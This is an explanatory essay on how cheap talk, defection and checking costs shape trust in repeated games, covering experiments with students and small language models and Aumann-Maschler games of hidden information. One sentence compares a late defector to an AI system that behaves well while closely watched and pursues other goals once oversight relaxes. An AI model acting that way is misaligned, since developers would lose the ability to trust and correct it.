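# How defectors erode trust in honest communication over repeated interactions

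## What honest communication and defection mean in repeated games

Game theorists treat honesty as a choice. An agent can say what it believes or plans, or say something else, and the listener can act on the message or ignore it. When the same agents interact repeatedly, a lie in one round also affects how much the listener trusts the speaker in the next.

Two business partners, Susan and Roberto, talk before each privately decides whether to put high or low effort into a joint venture. Susan says she will put in high effort, means it, and does. Roberto says the same but puts in low effort. With the payoffs below, he earns 8 and she earns 5. If he had kept his word, each would have earned 7. The partners and the payoffs come from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), a survey of what talk can achieve in games, and the game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Susan's payoff comes first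 in each cell.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each partner gets a higher payoff from low effort, whatever the other does, but both do better when both choose high effort (7 each) than when both choose low effort (6 each). This is a positive-sum game, meaning that some outcomes are better for every player than other outcomes.

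Susan is a candid agent, meaning her messages match what she believes or plans to do. Roberto is a defector, an agent that acts in its own interest at others' expense, often after signalling cooperation. He does something other than what he publicly announced, which is called commitment breaking. If Susan is a face-value receiver, she acts on every message as if it were true, whatever the sender did before, so Roberto can fool her every month. If she is a conditional believer, she believes a sender until she catches that sender in a lie. Trust is the probability a receiver gives to a message being true or a promise being kept.

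### Talk about the world

Cheap talk is communication that takes no money or effort to send, binds no one, and cannot be verified when sent. Roberto's promise meets all three conditions. A university degree is not cheap talk, because earning one takes years of work. Neither is a piano recital, because a pianist who plays well proves that she is at least that good, though she might be hiding greater skill, as Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games*.

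Farrell and Rabin think a message can be valuable even though it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, because people respond to messages and their responses affect payoffs. A listener with false beliefs makes mistakes, and if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's, those mistakes hurt the speaker too.

Their first example is about a fact. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. An employer, who thinks the two equally likely, has a demanding job and an easy one to fill. If Sally would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding one with low ability, she tells the employer the truth and he believes her. Her message is self-signalling, which means that she wants him to believe it if and only if it is true. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she would claim high ability either way,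 so the claim carries no information.

Most real cases fall between these two. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models them with a sender and a receiver whose interests overlap but differ by some bias. In this model, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the report becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

Suppose Sally's ability *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants to set the difficulty of her job at *t*, while Sally wants it slightly higher, at *t* + *b*, because harder jobs pay more. Each loses the square of the distance between the job's difficulty and their ideal. If the employer learns only that *t* lies in some interval, his best choice is the midpoint. If Sally's ability is exactly on the border between two intervals, she must be indifferent between their midpoints. Her ideal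 must therefore be halfway between them, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it.

With *b* = 1/20, at most three intervals fit: 0 to 2/15, 2/15 to 7/15, and 7/15 to 1. The employer responds with difficulties of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A Sally with ability 0.10 would like 0.15. Honesty gets her 0.07, and the smallest available exaggeration gets her 0.30, which is further off, so she tells the truth. Double the bias to 1/10 and only two messages survive, with the border at 0.3. At a bias of 1/4 or more, nothing gets through at all. (The original proof needed some repair. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in it, gave a counterexample and supplied a correct version. The theorem itself stands.)

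Even when honest communication is possible, the theory doesn't guarantee it. If the employer ignores everything Sally says, she may as well say things unrelated to the truth, and if she does that, he is right to ignore her. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver disregards them. Sobel notes that one exists in every cheap-talk game that has an equilibrium, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but find the prediction absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

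### Talk about intentions

Roberto's promise concerned his own future action, which he was still free to choose after speaking. So besides asking whether the speaker would want a false version of the message to be believed, the listener should ask whether the speaker would want to carry out the message once he thought the listener believed it. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this second test self-committing. Formally, the announced action and the listener's best response to it must form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice.

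A promise of high effort in the table above fails both tests. Roberto wants Susan to work hard whatever he plans to do, so the message is not self-signalling. It is not self-committing because, if he convinces her, low effort still gives him 8, compared with 7 for high effort. Even if Susan believed him, her best reply to a hard-working partner would be to slack.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran an experiment with students in Barcelona over ten rounds, with new random pairings in each. One member of each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, the other read it, and both then chose their actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 cases but kept their word in only 7 of those. Receivers cooperated after only 6 of the 71 announcements.

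The stag hunt is more favorable to cooperation. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag, which they can only catch together, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here a promise to hunt stag is self-committing, meaning that it is worth keeping if the listener believes it. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag too, she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits.

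Announcing "stag" is still not self-signalling, and Robert Aumann based an objection on this in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She earns 8 if Calliope goes after the stag and 7 if Calliope competes for rabbits, so she wants Calliope to expect a stag hunt. Aumann concluded that since Artemis would announce "stag" whatever her plan, Calliope learns nothing about the plan from the announcement. Farrell and Rabin thought this was a strong argument but suspected that talk would still help.

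In one experiment, players kept to an announced plan to cooperate far less often when they could gain by misleading each other. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports how students in Manchester played two stag hunts that differed only in what the safe choice earned. In both games, joint stag earned 1,000 points each and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In the first, the safe choice always earned 800, so a player who intended to play safe gained nothing by misleading the other. In the second, it earned 700 if the other also played safe and 900 if the other hunted stag, so a player who intended to play safe gained by persuading the other to hunt stag, as in Aumann's situation. Both players announced their intentions before choosing. When both had announced stag, players followed through over 96% of the time in the first game and just under half the time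 in the second. Pairs that had agreed on stag reached it in 137 of 148 cases in the first game and 32 of 130 in the second.

Charness, however, found that senders usually kept their promises in games of Aumann's kind. Across three versions, senders who announced stag played it 94% of the time. Compliance was again high (89%) when he ran the payoffs of Clark and colleagues' second game on his own subjects, so the payoffs alone do not explain the gap between the two studies. In Manchester both players announced at once by computer, while in Barcelona one player wrote on paper. Subjects in the two cities may also have expected different things of their partners. Charness leaves open which difference was responsible. When senders had to fix their action before writing the message, however, only 57% of stag announcements were true. Senders who write first may persuade themselves as well as their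 partners to hunt stag, but those who have already chosen rabbits can use the message only to manipulate.

The stag hunt also shows how little distrust it takes to end cooperation. If *p* is Calliope's trust in the promise, hunting stag earns her 9*p* on average and hunting rabbits earns her 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so stag is the better choice only when *p* is at least 7/8. If her partner breaks more than one promise in eight, she does better hunting rabbits. One of Charness's versions used these payoffs multiplied by ten, and the senders kept 79 of 89 promises, or 89%, about one percentage point above the threshold.

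### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The standard small example is matching pennies. *A very fast intro to classic game theory*, a set of teaching notes, contrasts it with the stag hunt, where the players agree on which outcome is best. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show a coin. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Ann's payoff is listed first.

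| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose Ben announces heads and Ann believes him, so she shows heads. He loses if he told the truth, and she loses if he lied. Either way, the message helps one of them exactly as much as it hurts the other.

No cheap talk can improve on this in equilibrium. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that each side can secure by its own play. In matching pennies the value is 0, and either player secures it by tossing the coin. Imagine an equilibrium in which talk earned Ben more than 0. Ann would then be getting less than 0, and she could do better by ignoring him and tossing her coin. Imagine instead that his talk earned Ann more than 0. Ben could then babble, toss his own coin, and be back at 0. So both end up with exactly the value, as if nobody had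 spoken. The face-value receiver and the candid sender are both handing money to an opponent, and the sensible level of trust is the one Ann would have had with her ears covered. (If the players meet repeatedly and one of them has private information, actions can leak what words do not.)

### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, players play the same game many times and can see what happened in earlier rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of the next round relative to this one, or equivalently the chance that there is a next round. Grim trigger is the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. The folk theorem is a family of results. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than they can guarantee alone can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game.

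In the repeated version, suppose Susan plays grim trigger. If Roberto works hard every month, he earns 7 each time. If he cheats, he gets 8 once and 6 from then on. Cheating gains him 1 now and loses him 1 in every later month, so he does at least as well by being honest if δ is at least 1/2. This breaks down if both know which month is the last, because cheating in that month can't be punished later. Since both will slack off in the last month anyway, the threat of punishment has no force in the month before it, and so on back to the first month.

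The folk theorem describes only what can happen, and permanent low effort is still an equilibrium. It also doesn't help Ann and Ben, because their game is zero-sum. No outcome gives both players more than they can already secure, so there is no joint gain for a threat to protect.

Repetition can make Roberto's promise to cooperate self-committing. With δ = 3/4, we can compare the total discounted payoffs from two plans, grim trigger and permanent low effort. Two grim-trigger players earn 28 each, and two permanent slackers earn 24 each. If one partner plays grim trigger and the other always slacks, the slacker gets 26 and the grim-trigger player gets 23. These payoffs form a stag hunt. "I'll cooperate as long as you do" is self-committing because Roberto prefers 28 to 26 if he thinks Susan will cooperate on the same terms. Farrell and Rabin describe the same situation between two rival firms,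 one of which proposes that both restrict output, and they note that Aumann's objection still applies. Even if Roberto intends to slack forever, he wants Susan to believe his promise, since fooling her for one month gets him 26 instead of the 24 he would get by slacking openly.

Lying would stop being worthwhile if its aftermath left the liar worse off than never having had the listener's trust. Farrell and Rabin allow that this may be the case in practice. In this game, though, Susan cannot make the aftermath that bad by herself. Roberto would regret his promise only if he earned less than 5⅓ a month after betraying her, and low effort guarantees him 6 whatever she does. Any further penalty has to come from outside the partnership, for example from other people who hear what he did and decline to work with him.

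## Promises before a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Defectors promise to cooperate as readily as honest players do, so an honest player's score depends on how it responds to its partner's moves.

In this model, everyone in a large population promises to cooperate, but a share *q* are defectors. Players pair off at random and play repeatedly with the same partner. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

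### Three responses to a promise

In this game, a face-value receiver cooperates in every round, a conditional believer plays grim trigger, and a defector defects from the first round. For now, each player sees their partner's move after every round without losing any payoff.

Two players who keep their promises earn 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A defector paired with a face-value receiver earns 5 per round, 5/(1 − δ) in total, and the receiver earns nothing. Paired with a conditional believer, the defector earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The conditional believer gets 0 in the first round and 1 from then on, or δ/(1 − δ). Two defectors earn 1/(1 − δ) each. With δ = 0.9, the player named on the left earns these totals:

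| | Partner: face-value receiver | Partner: conditional believer | Partner: defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Face-value receiver** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Conditional believer** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Defector** | 50 | 14 | 10 |

If all the non-defectors are face-value receivers, a defector earns more than they do for every *q* and δ. A face-value receiver averages 3(1 − *q*)/(1 − δ), and a defector averages [5(1 − *q*) + *q*]/(1 − δ). More patience doesn't change which one earns more, because it raises both totals by the same factor.

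Among conditional believers, though, a face-value receiver can earn more than a defector. With δ = 0.9, 10% defectors and nearly everyone else a conditional believer, a face-value receiver averages 27 and a defector 13.6. The conditional believers' retaliation makes defection unprofitable, and the face-value receiver benefits without retaliating. It still earns slightly less than the conditional believers, who average 27.9.

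When all the non-defectors are conditional believers, they do at least as well as the defectors if

(1 − *q*) [(3 − δ)/(1 − δ) − 5] ≥ *q*.

The term in brackets is how much more a player earns by keeping the promise than by defecting when the partner is a conditional believer. Keeping the promise earns 3/(1 − δ), and defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The right-hand side is the loss from meeting a defector. A conditional believer earns 0 instead of 1 in the first round and the same as a defector after that, so it loses exactly 1 in each such meeting.

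At δ = 0.6 the bracket equals 1, so conditional believers do at least as well as defectors as long as defectors make up no more than half the population. At δ = 0.9 it equals 16, and the limit rises to 16/17, or about 94%. At δ = 0.5 it is zero, so believers do worse if there are any defectors at all. If a single lie ends the trust, the loss from trusting a defector is small relative to the gains from a long relationship.

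Face-value receivers make defection more profitable. With δ = 0.9 and 10% defectors, as before, suppose face-value receivers gradually replace conditional believers. Once face-value receivers make up about 40% of the population, defectors earn more than conditional believers. The model also assumes that new partners know nothing about a defector's past, although gossip or public records could warn them.

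### What a chat does to trust

When a player is deciding whether to cooperate, 1 − *q* is its trust in its partner's promise. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andres (2023) treats this trust as what communication changes.

Economists have two standard tests for whether players will settle on cooperation when both cooperation and defection are equilibria. Cooperation is Pareto dominant, as Andres uses the term, if grim trigger beats constant defection for a player who is certain that the other plays grim trigger. It is risk dominant if grim trigger beats constant defection for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect forever. With the payoffs above, cooperation passes the first test if δ is at least 0.5 and the second if δ is at least 0.6. Neither threshold changes when the players can talk beforehand, because each test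 assumes a fixed level of trust.

Andres assumes instead that talk raises trust above one half but not to certainty. Players therefore need less patience to cooperate than they would without talk. But they still care about the sucker's payoff, which a player earns by cooperating while the other defects, because they think this might happen to them.

He tested this on 132 students at the University of Potsdam. Mutual cooperation earned 90 points each, mutual defection 80 each, and defecting on a cooperator 100. The sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector, was 70 for some students and 0 for others. In each of these two groups, some students could chat freely by computer for 60 seconds before the first round and the others could not. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Each student played five repeated games, each with a new partner. In the first and last games, they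 also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate in the first round, before seeing what the partner had done.

| | No chat, sucker's payoff 70 | No chat, sucker's payoff 0 | Chat, sucker's payoff 70 | Chat, sucker's payoff 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, first game | 55% | 35% | 82% | 85% |
| Average trust, last game | 41% | 16% | 82% | 68% |
| Cooperation in opening rounds, all games | 51% | 22% | 97% | 78% |
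| Cooperation in all rounds, all games | 44% | 15% | 92% | 72% |

Chat greatly increased cooperation at both payoffs. Andres's inequality also shows how much trust the students needed. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating is worthwhile at a trust of one third or more if the sucker's payoff is 70, and at four fifths or more if it is 0. Students who could chat and risked little stayed far above their threshold, and all of them cooperated in the opening round of the last game. Those who could chat but risked getting nothing began at 85%, barely above theirs. By the last game their average trust had fallen to 68%, and cooperation in the opening round had dropped from 87% to 70%. Since they had a new partner every time, they had probably become warier of promises in general. (An average hides a lot, of course. Students who couldn't chat and had a sucker's payoff of 70 were above their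 threshold on average, yet only about half of them cooperated.)

The effect of chat is statistically clear, although Andres had not preregistered that hypothesis. The evidence that the sucker's payoff still matters after a chat is weaker. The difference was significant in the last game (p = 0.035) but fell just short of the 5% level over all five games (p = 0.055), and there was no difference in the first game. Students met partners only within groups of six, so each treatment had just five to seven independent groups.

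Andres also used a clustering algorithm to sort the 150 chats by content. In one cluster, the students mostly agreed to cooperate, with words like "perfect" and "super". In the other, they also discussed defection, risk and trust. Two human coders divided the chats in much the same way. This shows only that students had doubts while they were talking. Andres takes it as a sign that the doubts remained, but the estimates students gave afterwards are better evidence of whether they did.

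Andres allowed chat only before the first round because he didn't want students to apologize after a defection and negotiate a fresh start. His results therefore don't cover how talk can repair trust. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a language model, lists such renegotiation as one way talk can sustain cooperation, along with agreeing on a plan and feeling bound by a promise. In *Cooperating with machines*, 66 volunteers played three games, including a prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with a computer program. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between people and between people and the program.

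### The cost of checking

Conditional belief works only if players find out whether their partners kept their word, which often takes effort. For example, an online buyer may need time to tell genuine goods from fakes.

Suppose a conditional believer in the first game gives up 0.25 of its payoff each round to learn what its partner did, and stops checking once it catches a lie. With δ = 0.9, it now earns 27.5 with an honest partner, while a face-value receiver, which never checks, still earns 30. Conditional believers earn more than face-value receivers only if defectors make up more than two ninths of the population (about 22%). Below that share, if players copy whoever earns most, conditional believers disappear, and defectors can then exploit the face-value receivers who remain.

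Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, studied a strategy between these extremes called trust-based cooperation. Their model has no messages, so players judge partners only by their moves. The benchmark is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, so it has to check that move every round. Trust-based cooperation starts out as tit-for-tat and counts the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections. Once the count reaches three, it keeps cooperating and checks each round with a probability of only one in four. If it finds a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

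In the standard case, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, mutual defection 0, defecting on a cooperator 2, and cooperating alone −1. Each check subtracts 0.25, and the game lasts 50 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each net 0.75 per round. Two trust-based cooperators also net 0.75 each for the first three rounds, and about 0.94 after that.

Han and colleagues then let strategies compete in a population of 100 agents who tended to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally tried something new. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced an agent's payoff by up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did well only when the reduction was close to zero, and agents that always defect took over when it was very large.

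A late defector exploits trust-based cooperation by cooperating until its partner stops checking every round and defecting from then on. Han and colleagues assume that it knows exactly when this happens, which they describe as the worst case. If the partner then checks one round in four, the late defector defects about four times before the partner notices. Over 50 rounds it earns about 10 points, compared with the 46 that a second trust-based cooperator would earn from the same partner. The late defector earns more as checks become rarer, and by Han and colleagues' payoff formulas it does better than the second cooperator once checks come less often than about once in 29 rounds. In the competition between strategies, late defectors took over when checks were rare and each one reduced the checker's payoff by a moderate amount. When checks were rare but reduced the payoff only slightly, adding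 the trust-based strategies could reduce cooperation, because tit-for-tat alone would have kept defectors out.

Late defectors also flourished when relationships were short and stakes very high. With games of 20 rounds and payoffs multiplied by 1,000, trust-based cooperation almost vanished. Han and colleagues explain that a few rounds of betrayal then earn more than honest partners can make up in the remaining time. The way strategies spread may also contribute, because higher stakes widen payoff differences, which in their model makes agents copy the higher earner more reliably. In longer games, trust-based cooperation stayed common even at high stakes.

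Checking less often has another advantage if players sometimes defect by accident. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. A trust-based cooperator misses any mistake in a round it doesn't check, so cooperation continues. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, added such mistakes to the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation the most when players made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of their moves. Reducing checks from one round in four to one in 25 lowered cooperation there but raised it in the stag hunt, where a player has no reason to defect on a partner who cooperates.

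Neither model includes forgiveness, so a trust-based cooperator that has caught one defection never relaxes its checks again. Perret and colleagues note that letting trust recover could support more cooperation but might also lead to more elaborate exploitation. They also compare the late defector to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch it closely but pursues other goals once they relax their oversight.

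### Language models that exchange messages

In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without telling them how long it would last. The models were Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, all openly available and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The instructions presented the game in six ways, for example as a business deal, a team task or international relations. In half the games, each model sent its partner one sentence before every choice. The instructions told the models that messages were not binding and to read them cautiously. Lorè and Heydari ran 100 games for each combination of model, framing and messaging condition.

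To see how steady the models' behavior was, the researchers calculated the cooperation rate in every round for each condition, fitted a smooth curve to the ten rates, and measured how far the actual rates typically strayed from it. Messages significantly reduced this variability in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and framing. For Qwen in the business framing, the typical deviation dropped from 41 percentage points to less than half a percentage point. Falcon and Gemma were already fairly steady without messages and changed much less.

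Random sampling of the models' outputs was not the main cause of the swings. When Lorè and Heydari removed that randomness, Qwen and Granite without messages still swung widely in 11 of their 12 framings. Messages eliminated the swings in nine of these and greatly reduced them in the other two. In the social framing, however, messages introduced swings in Falcon and Gemma.

The published results cover only variability and give no average cooperation rates, so they don't show that messages increased cooperation. Two models that defect in every round are also perfectly steady. A follow-up, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), tested the same four models in the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and in three other games. Messages increased the share of cooperative choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game,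 and raised average payoffs. They also made play steadier. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen changed its action between rounds 85% of the time without messages and 13% with them. Granite went from 95% to 24%, Gemma from 44% to 22%, and Falcon from 52% to 36%.

This is weak evidence of growing trust, because the messages may partly have corrected a quirk of these small models. Without messages, Qwen switched actions after every round in 92% of its records across the four games. It did so even in a game where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does, so fear of betrayal cannot explain the switching. Lorè and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce the same pattern. Repetition doesn't reliably help language models cooperate. In most of the cases that *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared, agents cooperated less in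 repeated games than in single ones.

Lorè and colleagues also tested whether the content of a message mattered. They replayed recorded games and recalculated each model's next choice after replacing its partner's message with unrelated text. Compared with no message, the unrelated text reduced Falcon's expected switching by 4.8 percentage points, about as much as the real message did (4.4 points). Qwen responded more to content: the real message reduced its switching by 13 points and the unrelated text by 7. In another test, the effect of a cooperative or selfish message on a model's steadiness depended on what its partner had just done. Neither experiment included a partner that lied on purpose, so they don't show how quickly these models would stop believing one.

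## Private information in a repeated zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, players can't punish a liar by withdrawing cooperation, because there is none to withdraw. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies every day, Ben promises to announce his coin truthfully, and Ann threatens never to listen to him again if he lies. The threat doesn't deter Ben, however much he values future payoffs, because he can average 0 even if she ignores him, but would lose 1 every day if he kept his promise and she believed him.

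No other equilibrium of the repeated game gives either player more. Every equilibrium must give each player at least what that player can secure alone, as Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) note in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, and in a zero-sum game only the value of the game does that for both. Fixing the number of rounds doesn't help either player. The folk theorem for that case, as stated in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), requires that each player have a one-round equilibrium that pays more than the player can secure alone, and zero-sum games have none.

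So far, both players know the payoffs. If only Ann knows them, she has something to hide, and repetition changes how she should play.

### Using a secret gives it away

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, working partly with Richard Stearns, studied this problem in the late 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Forges (2019) recounts in *Games with incomplete information* that one worry was that American forces would reveal what they knew by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run. Their reports were hard to obtain until they appeared as a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

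In the basic model, chance picks one of two payoff tables. Ann learns which one, but Ben knows only the odds. They then play using that table in every round. Each sees the other's moves, but Ben doesn't see the payoffs. Both care about their average payoff over many rounds.

In the first example, we can think of Ann as a thief and Ben as a guard. Valuable goods are in either the north or the south warehouse, with equal probability. Every night Ann visits one warehouse and Ben guards one. She gains 1 if she visits the one with the goods while he guards the other. Ben loses whatever she gains, so the table lists only her payoffs.

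| | Goods north, Ben guards south | Goods north, Ben guards north | Goods south, Ben guards south | Goods south, Ben guards north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann visits north** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann visits south** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Ann goes straight to the goods, she earns 1/2 on average on the first night, because Ben guards the wrong warehouse half the time. But now he knows where the goods are, so he guards that warehouse from then on and she earns nothing more.

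She can instead toss a coin every night, as if she didn't know where the goods were. She then picks the right warehouse half the time and, averaged over the two possible locations, finds it unguarded half of those times, so she earns 1/4 per night. After two nights she has 1/2, the same as if she had used her knowledge openly, and from the third night on she is ahead. With a discount factor δ, she earns a total of 1/[4(1 − δ)] by tossing the coin, which exceeds 1/2 when δ is above 1/2. Concealment is therefore worthwhile if she is patient enough, whereas patience gave Roberto a reason to keep his word.

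If the number of nights is fixed, Ann can do slightly better by tossing the coin until the last night and then going to the goods, since Ben will have no chance to respond.

Ann doesn't speak to Ben in this game, but he can learn where the goods are by watching her. To keep her secret, she has to act as if she didn't know it either, so knowing it earns her nothing. She gets 1/4 per night, the same as if neither of them knew where the goods were. She does benefit from Ben's ignorance, since she would get 0 if they both knew.

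The second example replaces each 1 with −1. Suppose Ann has to travel by one of two roads every day, and she knows which one has enough cover for an ambush. She loses 1 if she takes that road while Ben is waiting there, and otherwise the payoff is 0. Ann should take the safe road every day. Ben quickly works out where the cover is, but he can't use this knowledge because she is never there. She gets 0, her best possible payoff. If she hid what she knew by tossing a coin, she would lose 1/4 per day.

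### How much to reveal

Aumann and Maschler found a general way to tell how much the informed player should reveal. Let *p* be the probability Ben gives to the first table, and let *u*(*p*) be the value of a single round if neither player knows which table is in use.

For the warehouses, *p* is the probability that the goods are north. If Ann visits north with probability *x*, she earns *px* on average when Ben guards south and (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) when he guards north. She guarantees herself the highest average when these are equal, at *x* = 1 − *p*. So *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at even odds. For the roads, the same calculation gives *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*).

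The concave envelope of *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. It is like a string pulled tight over the graph of *u*. The warehouse graph is a hill, so the string lies on it everywhere and the envelope is also *p*(1 − *p*). The roads graph is a valley that starts and ends at 0, so the string runs straight across and the envelope is 0.

The theorem is that, as the number of rounds grows, the value per round approaches the envelope at Ben's initial belief. If the envelope equals *u* there, Ann can do no better in the long run than by playing as if she were ignorant. If it is higher than *u*, she should reveal at least some of what she knows.

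Renault (2018), in an encyclopedia article with the same title as the book, explains why Ann can earn this much. Suppose she chooses her first move at random, with odds that depend on the true table. Ben's belief then moves up or down, but his possible new beliefs must average to his original one. Ann can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition. She can then play as if she didn't know the true table, at whichever belief results, and earn the corresponding average of *u*. The envelope is the highest such average.

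She can't earn more because Ben's belief must eventually settle down. The expected sum of its squared changes is at most *p*(1 − *p*), however long the game lasts. At even odds, his belief therefore changes by at most five percentage points per round on average over 100 rounds, and by at most half a percentage point over 10,000. When Ann's moves barely change his belief, she is playing almost as if she had no private information, so she can earn little more than *u* at that belief. According to Sorin's *Reviews and Comments*, her average payoff over *n* rounds therefore exceeds the envelope by at most a constant divided by √*n*.

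### Bluffing

Ben can update his belief correctly only if he knows how Ann chooses her moves, and she might try to mislead him. Suppose she visits the empty warehouse on the first night. If Ben assumes the goods are where she went, he guards the empty warehouse from then on, and she steals the goods every night. If he expects this trick, he guards the other warehouse and she gets nothing. Always starting with the empty warehouse therefore reveals as much as always starting with the full one.

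Sorin explains that Aumann and Maschler used a theorem by David Blackwell to make the uninformed player immune to bluffing. In the warehouse game, Ben applies Blackwell's method by keeping two running averages of what Ann would have earned per night, one assuming the goods are north and the other assuming they are south. He can calculate both because he has seen all the moves. If only one average is above 1/4, he guards that warehouse. If both are, he guards each with a probability proportional to how far its average exceeds 1/4. If neither is, he can guard either one.

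Whatever Ann does, this rule keeps both averages from exceeding 1/4 by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the game is repeated. Ben can use it without judging whether she is bluffing.

### Telling part of the truth

In some games Ann does best by revealing part of what she knows. Renault gives an example with two equally likely tables, A and B, in which Ben has three options. The numbers are again Ann's payoffs.

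| | A: left | A: middle | A: right | B: left | B: middle | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Ann reveals the table, Ben plays middle in A and left in B, and she gets 0. If she reveals nothing, he plays right, and her gains and losses cancel out to 0.

Instead, she can choose a row at random before the first round and stick to it. She chooses top with probability 3/4 in A and bottom with probability 3/4 in B. When Ben sees top, he should believe that the table is A with probability 3/4. He then loses an average of 3 per round if he plays left and 1 if he plays middle or right. If he sees bottom, he loses an average of 3 with middle and 1 with left or right. Either way, Ann earns an average of at least 1 per round. The envelope at even odds is also 1, so no strategy earns her more in the long run.

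Ben is now too unsure of the table to play middle safely, but Ann's choice of row depends on the table closely enough that right isn't safe either. Her choice works like a statement that is true three times out of four, and Ben isn't gullible, because he trusts it with probability exactly 3/4. He can't avoid the loss by ignoring her choice, since he still loses 1 per round on average if he always plays right.

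In all these examples the table stays the same. If it can change, what Ben has learned goes out of date, and Ann may have reason to reveal information more than once. Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, worked out the informed player's best strategy when only she sees the changes and rounds follow each other very quickly. In general, she alternates between phases in which she reveals nothing and phases in which she reveals something. With the payoffs of the warehouse game she still always plays as if she did not know the table, and with those of the road game she reveals the truth in every round.

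### Can people hide what they know?

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested these predictions at the University of Strasbourg. In their version of the warehouse game, the informed player earned 10 points for a success and the opponent earned 10 points otherwise. The two players' points therefore added up to 10 in each round rather than zero, which doesn't affect the strategy. The subjects stayed in the same pairs for 20 games, four at each length from one to five rounds. In 33 pairs, one player knew which table was in use, while in a control group neither player knew.

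The table shows points per round for the player in Ann's role. The second column assumes that she always uses her knowledge openly and that her opponent takes full advantage of this.

| Rounds | Best play by both | Full disclosure | Informed subjects | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 3.53 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
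| 5 | 3.07 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 2.10 |

Informed subjects revealed too much of their private information. Their opponents chose the right response more often than they could have by guessing, although in theory the opponents should have learned almost nothing before the last round. Informed subjects earned significantly less than the theoretical value in the two-round games (p = 0.04), and the shortfall in the five-round games was close to significant (p = 0.065). Nick Feltovich also found, in an earlier experiment with the two-round game, that informed players used their information too much.

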